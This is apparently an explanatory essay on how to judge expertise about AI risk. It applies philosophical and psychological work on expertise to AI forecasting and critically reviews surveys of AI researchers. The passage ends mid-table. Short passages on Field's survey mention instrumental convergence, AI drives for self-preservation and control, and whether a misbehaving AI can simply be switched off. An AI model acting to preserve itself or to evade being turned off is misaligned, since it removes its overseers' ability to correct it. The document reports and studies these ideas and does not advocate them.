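# Who Counts as an Expert on AI Risk: Technical Knowledge, Policy Judgement and Advocacy by Non-Specialists

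## What expertise is and how an outsider can judge it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse, or behaviour their developers did not intend. Judgements of its size range from negligible to a substantial chance of human extinction, and veteran AI researchers hold views near both ends. Economists, lawyers, philosophers, executives and campaigners also take part in the dispute, and many of them have never trained a model. People on all sides often respond to opponents, including researchers, by saying they are not experts.

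Most readers cannot check the technical arguments, so they must decide whom to believe. One way is to discount some speakers, giving their statements less weight as evidence because of who they are. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traced the problem of recognizing experts to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Kinds of expertise

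Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in a particular field, gained by study and practice. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about the field, far more than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions with them. A reputational expert is someone widely regarded as an expert, rightly or wrongly. Goldman also concedes a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may be wrong on the main question. On AI risk, the weaker sense is often the only one anybody can apply, because whether advanced systems will cause a catastrophe is still an open question and nobody can yet tell which researchers are right about it.

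The sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, classified expertise by what a person can do. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists, for example, starts with no expertise in physics. With work, the sociologist can gain interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field competently with its practitioners. Few go on to gain contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. In AI, a person with contributory expertise can train a model, or design and run an experiment on one. A regulator or reporter who has spent years talking to researchers may have interactional expertise without being able to do either. A non-specialist on AI is anyone who lacks contributory expertise in AI research, however eminent they are in another field.

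Neither kind of expertise requires formal qualifications. Collins and Evans take their main example from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated the hill pastures. The sociologist Brian Wynne had found that local sheep farmers, who had no such qualifications, knew a great deal about the ecology of their flocks and the behaviour of rainwater on the fells, which was relevant to limiting the contamination. They had also farmed beside a nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts, and in some respects as more expert than the government scientists.

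Collins and Evans also argue that a scientist whose specialism lies elsewhere has nothing special to offer on a technical question and should count as an ordinary citizen. Part of their reason is that, in studies of scientific disputes, researchers in the middle of a dispute hear every counter-argument and stay unsure for a long time, while scientists further away learn of it from summaries and become certain sooner. They allow one partial exception, which they call referred expertise. The manager of a large physics project cannot do all the science he coordinates, but he knows what doing it involves because he has done related science himself.

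Collins and Evans start from the "core-set", a small group of perhaps a dozen scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the disputed point. In *Constructing Expertise*, Rip (2003) criticised core-sets as a starting point. They raise at least one clear problem for AI risk, because it is hard to decide who belongs in the core-set and that choice partly determines the answer. If the core-set is the people who build the most capable models, most of its members have never studied catastrophic harm. If it is AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, then it leaves out most AI researchers, and a sceptic can object that people who think the danger is small seldom choose that career.

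### What a novice has to go on

Outsiders often can't wait for researchers to agree because, as Collins and Evans point out, political decisions come faster than scientific consensus. Goldman describes a novice in this position, who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to test theirs against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments the two present, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the speakers' interests and biases, and their track records.

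Judging experts by their arguments is the obvious approach, but also the hardest. Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can check, and an outsider also struggles to judge how well those statements support the conclusion. Still, if one expert rebuts each piece of her opponent's evidence and the opponent never manages to rebut hers, that is some sign that she knows more. The sign is weak, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem to have mastered a subject just by being quick and fluent. In disputes about AI, an outsider can at least notice whether a speaker has answered the other side's actual argument or a cruder version of it.

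An outsider may also consider how many experts agree, but Goldman warns against treating people who copy one another as independent evidence. A second person's agreement is extra evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Someone who adopts a colleague's opinion 40 percent of the time, whether or not the colleague is right, also adds nothing. A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and reached their views more independently.

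Counting expert opinions works best when nearly all the experts agree. Collins and Evans give the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at around room temperature. Most people who follow the news know that scientists tested the claim and rejected it. They can reasonably rely on that verdict, even though Martin Fleischmann, a founder of the field who continued to believe in it, knew far more of the science than they did. Outsiders have no such verdict to rely on for AI risk.

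Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts rather than a separate kind of evidence. When a university awards a degree, it certifies that the holder has mastered the methods, and knows or accepts the propositions, that established people in the field consider fundamental. If those people are mistaken, the graduate very likely is too. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but that their expertise is scientifically very doubtful. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can build and test models, but the examiners did not assess whether the holder can estimate the chance of a catastrophe or foresee the effects of a law.

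A novice can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman reports a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. When one of two experts has a clear motive to mislead and the other has none, the novice has good reason to prefer the second. The test is less useful when both have motives. An employee of an AI company may gain by playing down the danger, but may also gain by emphasising how powerful the company's product is. A safety researcher's grants may depend on funders who think the danger is real. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the novice then hears it from every expert he consults. His example is a research community that habitually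 overstates the strength of its findings to outsiders to attract money.

Goldman thinks a person's track record, meaning their past claims checked against what happened, may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can sometimes use it because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be checkable by anyone later. In 2000 only astronomers could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If a person repeatedly makes statements of this kind and they come true, the novice can infer that she has knowledge he lacks, and can then extend some trust to the people she trained or vouches for. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have such records. Track records are further limited for AI because, although claims about what next year's models will do can be checked next year, a claim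 that AI will one day cause a disaster can be confirmed only if the disaster happens, and a long period without one refutes it only slowly.

### What years of practice teach

When no track record is available, people often cite experience instead, saying that the speaker has worked on AI for decades and has a feel for it. Psychologists have studied when such a feel deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career showing how professional judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good snap decisions. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise is real but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

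Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for intuitive expertise. The environment must be regular enough that noticeable cues reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers do not, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have moved the price. Long-term political forecasting does not meet both conditions either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, which they attribute to the task rather than the people.

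People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was probably spreading the disease and making his own predictions come true.

A professional's authority may not extend to all of the profession's work, because people are usually skilled at some of its tasks and unskilled at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Professionals' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they do well, because a judgement based on real skill feels the same to them as one based on a crude rule of thumb.

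Applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to AI development is an inference, since they did not write about it. Much of the daily work seems to meet them. An engineer changes a setting or a data set, starts a training run, and often sees within hours whether the error rate falls. After a few thousand repetitions, the engineer can probably sense which run will fail, or when a gain on a test is too good to be true. Predicting what the next generation of models will do seems to meet the conditions less well, because engineers can check a prediction only after developers have built the models, and each generation differs from the one the engineers learned on. Much of the feedback on everyday harms such as fraud goes to security teams and the police, and little reaches the people who train models.

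Experts have had no feedback on their judgments about an AI catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein's nearest parallel is a crew of experienced firefighters in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its structural supports. The crew know fires well, but they have never had a chance to learn how this building behaves. An engineer's feeling that AI systems are harmless, based on years of working with them, therefore deserves little weight on this point, and so does a colleague's dread if it is only a feeling.

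This limit applies to intuition, not to reasoned argument. Years of technical work also teach people facts relevant to danger, such as how a model's behaviour can change after further training, or which faults the usual tests tend to miss. Engineers can write these facts down for others to check, so nobody needs to trust their instinct. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers, like weather forecasters, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. They connect this habit with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Structural engineering fits that description, but research on the most advanced AI systems fits it less well because its methods change from year to year.

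### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, went on to claim that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused them of fraud. Ballantyne criticises people for holding confident opinions outside their field, but he does not object to their looking into questions there.

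Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is fair when the other field is astrology, but an outsider can seldom tell a worthless field from an unfamiliar one. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but the trespasser then has to explain why informed people still disagree. The third, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that skill in one field carries over to another. He discusses experiments on learning, including one in which schoolboys who had been taught how water bends light adapted better than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. The tasks at the two depths were nearly identical, and researchers who have looked for transfer between distant tasks are often pessimistic about it. General habits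 such as considering both sides do not help much when a person does not know the other side's evidence.

All three can easily occur in discussions of AI risk. A machine learning researcher may think that economists have nothing useful to say about automation, and a philosopher may think that an argument about rational agents settles how trained networks will behave. Someone who has founded a successful company may assume that their judgement is just as good on arms control.

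Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is an unusually hybridized question, because it involves computer science, security, economics, international politics and, for some scenarios, biology. Nobody is expert in all of these, so the charge of trespassing applies to everyone who gives a confident answer, including AI researchers who make that charge against philosophers. Ballantyne suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions". He advises people who do so to put their answers to colleagues from the other fields and listen to their objections.

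If everyone trespasses, a reader weighing testimony cannot use that charge to distinguish people who warn about AI from those who dismiss the warnings. The relevant questions are which of the needed fields a speaker lacks and whether he or she has consulted people who know them. On Ballantyne's account, people who trespass should lower their confidence. Becoming less sure that AI will cause a disaster does not give someone a reason to be sure that it will not.

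### The five questions

Treating AI risk as several subjects rather than one can reduce the trespassing. *Expert Judgments*, a Penn State course page on collecting expert judgements in general, recommends breaking complex judgements into simpler ones and separating technical judgements from value judgements as far as possible. AI risk divides into five questions, and different training is relevant to each.

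| Question | Training and experience that bear on it | When a wrong answer comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| What do AI systems do now? | Building and testing models; work in the occupation where people use them | Often within days, to anyone who tries the system |
| What will they be able to do? | AI research; knowledge of chips and investment; practice in forecasting | After months or years |
| How likely is severe harm? | AI safety research; computer security; biology, military affairs or other fields, depending on the harm | For small harms, after the event; for the largest, perhaps too late to matter |
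| What would a given policy change? | Law, economics and experience of regulation, with technical advice | Years after enactment, and mixed up with other causes |
| What risk is acceptable? | No training settles it | No observation can show it |

The division has limits. Ballantyne warns that narrowing a question helps only if the narrower question belongs to one field, and four of these five questions still draw on several. The answers also depend on one another, since someone who is badly wrong about what AI systems will be able to do will probably misjudge the harm and the policy too. But the division still lets a reader trust the same speaker more on some questions than on others.

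An engineer who has trained models for twenty years might tell a legislative committee that present systems make elementary mistakes, that they will not match human researchers within ten years, and that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand. She might add that a bill requiring safety tests would drive companies abroad and that the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

She deserves a good deal of trust on the mistakes, because she has contributory expertise and quick feedback, and a sceptical legislator can ask for a demonstration. But even here her expertise is partial. She may know how a model performs on standard tests and have little idea how it performs in a hospital. A nurse who uses it there every day could tell the committee that. Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so the committee should ask which systems she has worked with in recent months.

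Her ten-year forecast has a weaker basis. She knows which techniques are under development and where they tend to fail, and few outsiders do. But in twenty years of work she has had only a handful of chances to see a long-range forecast succeed or fail, and she spent most of those years on models much smaller and simpler than today's. The committee could ask what she predicted five years ago about the present. If she wrote it down and was roughly right, that is better evidence of her ability to forecast than her twenty years of experience.

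The figure of one in a thousand looks technical, and her profession lends it authority, but training models teaches only part of what she would need to know to estimate it. She would also need to judge how criminals and armies would use such systems, how well companies would guard them, and whether anyone would notice a fault in time. Nobody has data on some of this, so the estimate partly depends on what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, one that can be put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Ballantyne mentions that a trespasser can make a claim conditional on what another field establishes, which would keep her within her own field. She might say that if biologists are right about which steps in making a pathogen are hard, then present models do or do not help with those steps. The committee can then ask a biologist which steps are hard.

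She is close to a layperson on the bill. Assessing it requires policy competence, the ability to judge what a rule would do in practice, including its costs, enforcement, side effects and legal fit. Whether companies would move abroad depends on where their customers and investors are and on whether the law covers firms that sell into the country from abroad, and training models has taught her about neither. She can help with the narrower questions of whether the tests the bill requires exist and what they would cost to run. Her employer's interest also matters more here than it did on the first question, because the committee is less likely to catch an error.

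Her last claim is different, because whether a chance of disaster is worth the expected benefits depends on how one weighs lives, wealth and the interests of future people, and on who bears the risk and who agreed to it. Collins and Evans classify scientists both as specialists and as citizens. On this question she speaks as a citizen, so her opinion counts as much as that of anyone else the risk affects.

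Another engineer, also with twenty years' experience, might disagree with her on every point and tell the committee that the systems are already powerful, that they will overtake human researchers within three years, that catastrophe is likely, that the bill would prevent it, and that no such risk is tolerable. The committee should weigh his five answers the same way as hers.

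## Counting AI researchers: from the dispute over Stephen Hawking to the surveys

The most famous people who warned about AI in 2014 and 2015 were not AI researchers. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, Bill Gates had co-founded Microsoft, and Elon Musk ran a car company and a rocket company. Before they spoke, people who dismissed the danger usually said that only cranks believed in it. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that around 2007 most people told him to "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots". After Hawking, Gates and Musk voiced concern, along with hundreds of philosophers, cosmologists and investors, critics said instead that some academics and businesspeople might worry, but real experts in the field did not.

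Alexander took his examples from the press. A writer for *Popular Science* contrasted Gates with "genuine A.I. researchers", who supposedly had no such fears. A profile on the website Fusion presented Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, as exasperated by Musk and Hawking. On the blog Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam pointed out that none of the three men was an AI researcher and asked what actual researchers thought.

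The complaint about Hawking was fair. On Collins and Evans's account, a physicist has no special expertise on technical questions about AI, so Hawking's fame was no reason to believe him. But discounting him does not show what AI researchers believe. For that, the journalists quoted a few sceptics, usually Ng or Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

### Alexander's list

Alexander answered with a list of his own. He included only people who worked in AI or machine learning and were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or respected scientists at large companies. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) or about a near-term "singularity" (a runaway acceleration of technology). He named ten living researchers and two dead ones, Alan Turing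 and I. J. Good.

Alexander listed Stuart Russell first, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. To show the researchers' standing, Alexander cited prizes, fellowships and figures such as the more than a thousand papers that had cited one article by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

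That count shows that other researchers found Moravec's work on robot navigation useful, but not that he has thought well about machines replacing people. Moravec expects intelligent robots to succeed humanity and welcomes this, so citing him supports the prediction of very powerful AI but not the alarm about it.

The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher worried, though one name would have been enough. It doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander included only researchers who had made strong statements on the subject. A sceptic using the same standards of eminence could have compiled a list headed by Ng and LeCun. Alexander did not think the two groups were opposing camps. The sceptics he read kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level and that banning research would be foolish, and he wrote that leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. Krakovna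 (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, drew the same conclusion for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### What Etzioni's poll showed

Two philosophers had already surveyed expert opinion on AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the short questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. Others came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks. In Alexander's later comparison of the groups on Slate Star Codex, the full sample put the chance that human-level AI would end in existential catastrophe at 18 percent, while the most cited researchers put it at 8 percent.

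Adding the other three groups more than doubled the figure, although everyone answered the same question. The list of people a survey's organisers try to reach is called the sampling frame, and in a survey of experts it defines who counts as an expert.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and arranged a different one. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, wrote to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. Eighty of them (41 percent) replied. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years,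 and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article in *MIT Technology Review* appeared under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate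 change.

Dafoe and Russell were right to reject the inference, because when a technology will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions. Etzioni's poll was still good evidence in 2016 for the narrower claim that AAAI fellows did not think the danger imminent. It went to senior specialists and had a higher response rate than later, larger surveys, and 92.5 percent of respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Dafoe and Russell replied, however, that Bostrom had never said the danger was imminent.

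Etzioni's view was also milder than the headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years. In a response printed below Dafoe and Russell's article, he apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of such data comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers approached for the 2016 survey replied, about 22 percent. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 survey, the organisers collected the names of everyone who had published at six venues in the previous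 year and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92 percent. About 14 percent of those people took part.

AI Impacts ran the most recent wave of the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. They excluded people they had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies.

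Under this definition, a doctoral student with one accepted paper in the right year is an expert, but a retired pioneer who published nothing that year and an engineer whose company keeps its results secret are not. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the companies with the most capable models are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to. This may lower the estimates of risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical than those at leading companies that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate. The sample was small and the interviewers chose it, so it cannot show how large that difference is.

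The best-known question in the series concerns the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the December 2024 wave, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The change is less dramatic than the doubled median suggests, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

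Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. However, nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. If researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 percent. If the others were twice as likely to reply, it would be about 68 percent. In the 2023 wave, most of the groups that the organisers compared replied at similar rates. That reduces concern about bias between those groups, but it does not show whether worried people replied more often. Under either assumption, at least a large minority of publishing AI researchers appear to think the chance is far from negligible.

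The precise numbers are less reliable, because answers vary greatly with wording. The organisers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two questions are close to equivalent, but the dates by which the two groups saw a 50 percent chance are decades apart.

| AI Impacts wave | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
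|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2139 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondents have not settled on a date, whichever question one prefers, and the direction of change since 2022 is easier to trust than any year in the table. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, acknowledges that its respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Scientific American criticised that wave in an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that people underestimate how robust the method is because of various misunderstandings. A simpler weakness of the 2024 answers is that they were well over 18 months old when they appeared, and AI systems had become much more capable in the meantime.

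Researchers can also accept an argument for danger without thinking it urgent. In 2016 the organisers showed respondents a passage by Russell on why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, reported on Slate Star Codex that 70 percent said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63 percent thought work on that problem was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 47 percent in 2016 to 72 percent in the latest wave.

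Extinction is not these researchers' main worry even now. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of the 2024 respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 46 percent in powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The results do not contradict each other, because a person can think that a disaster has a one in ten chance and still spend more time worrying about fraud or fake videos. Researchers also disagree about what should follow. Asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 percent of the 2024 respondents chose faster than the current pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower.

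### Other definitions of an expert

For its 2025 report, the Pew Research Center drew its experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences who lived in the United States. Of these experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. This result and AI Impacts' result can both be true, although people quote the first to show that experts are optimists and the second to show that they are frightened. Pew asked what outcome people expected, while AI Impacts asked how likely the worst one was, and the same researcher may expect AI to do good and still see a 10 percent chance that it ends very badly.

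A team at MIT used a much wider definition. Its panel of 272 included AI researchers, policy advisers, governance specialists and two employees of an Australian bank, according to the trade magazine IDM's report on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panellists answered anonymously over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but the organisers counted losses of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, a far lower bar than extinction. A panel drawn from many fields suits a question that no single field can answer, but it also means that the "experts" in the headline were not all AI researchers.

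At the other extreme, a poll can have almost no sampling frame. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Playtech, describes an October 2026 survey by the outlet Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, which appear before peer review. Almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. That is close to the 34 percent in the AI Impacts wave, but with only 103 respondents and such loose criteria for inclusion, the similarity may be a coincidence.

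### The "wrong experts"

All these surveys treat AI researchers, or a group that includes them, as the people to ask. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are the wrong people. He points out that they usually specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at judging its dangers. Similarly, a software developer is not necessarily an expert on security, and someone who knows everything about cement may not know where a building needs emergency exits.

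He also replies to the complaint that many safety researchers do not write code. He says a person can understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons without having worked in a laboratory. And he thinks AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, since their careers and funding depend on AI development continuing unobstructed.

The argument is strong against anyone who cites a doctorate in machine learning as authority on extinction, since most AI researchers plausibly never practise assessing rare disasters. But the cement comparison overstates the case. People who plan emergency exits can study real fires and evacuations, while safety researchers have no past AI catastrophes to study. AI researchers are also closer to the subject of AI risk than cement experts are to emergency exits, because whether a trained network could form and pursue its own goals depends partly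 on how training works, which AI researchers know well.

Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about counting opinions. When critics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that facts are not subject to a vote and that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. Yet he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and the consensus he means is mostly that of safety researchers. By his own reasoning, a majority of safety researchers proves nothing either, unless there is some independent reason to think that they judge the danger better than other AI researchers do.

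Sceptics can reply that safety researchers are self-selected, because few people who think the danger is small enter the field. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if safety research flourished, and he suggests giving the evidence to impartial juries of scientists from outside the field. This is a sensible remedy for bias on both sides, but it gives the decision to people without formal training in the subject, whose opinions he says elsewhere should be significantly discounted.

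### Does learning about the risk make people worry?

If studying AI safety makes people more worried, that would be some reason to think that unworried AI researchers have not met the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for such a link. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 people he knew through LinkedIn, and members of a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety. In total, 111 people replied, or about 10 percent. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent, about ten people, were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme.

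According to Field's abstract, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. The abstract also gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The detailed results show that more respondents had heard of the concept than that. The 21 percent are those who said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little.

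Field found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

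The relationship is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One answer therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of that may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are much more worried than everyone else.

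Vocabulary is also a poor measure of understanding. In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing a model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many must have accepted part of the idea behind instrumental convergence without recognising the term. A sceptic could also use a vocabulary test against the most concerned respondents, who were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts.

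Familiarity and concern can go together even when study changes nobody's mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom are already worried about catastrophe. Thirty percent of the worried and 2 percent of the others decide to specialise in safety.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Take up safety work | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| Do other work | 70 | 882 | 7.4% |

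In the example, the literature convinced no one. Someone who surveyed this field would still find that safety specialists were more than eight times as likely to be worried as their colleagues, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the literature had convinced the specialists.

Now suppose that the literature does persuade some people, and that six of the 18 unworried specialists become worried. The share of specialists who are worried rises to 36 out of 48, or 75 percent. But it would also reach 75 percent if the literature persuaded nobody and eight of the unworried specialists lost interest and left, since 30 of the remaining 40 would be worried. A single survey would produce the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, someone would have to record people's views before they began studying the subject and follow them afterwards, including the ones who left.

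Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading about AI risk changes opinions. He asked respondents to rate nine statements about AI, randomly assigned each of them a short passage to read, and asked them to rate the statements again. Some read Russell on the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals, others read a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress or an older warning about technology, and a comparison group read a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people completed the second rating, and five minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study would do. Still, the result does not support the idea that sceptical researchers would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

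Self-selection can produce very large differences between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, roughly three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in question wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

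The same objection applies to AI researchers in general. People who think a technology is useless or monstrous seldom spend their careers building it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Neither group's majority can settle the matter, though self-selection does not show that either group is wrong. The 30 worried people in the example may have had excellent reasons before they changed jobs, and an outsider would have to examine those reasons instead of counting the people who hold them.

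### Four criteria applied to six people

In public arguments, people name someone and say that he is or is not an expert, usually judging by a degree, citations, years spent building AI, or publications on its dangers. They seldom refer to a survey's sampling frame. Six of the people named most often are Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Russell, Bostrom, Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. All except LeCun have warned of catastrophe.

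| | Highest earned degree | Citations for research | Building AI systems | Publications on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Doctorate in AI | Among the most cited in AI | Since the 1970s | Few, and recent |
| LeCun | Doctorate in computer science | Among the most cited in AI | Since the 1980s | Few; mostly argues in public that the danger is small |
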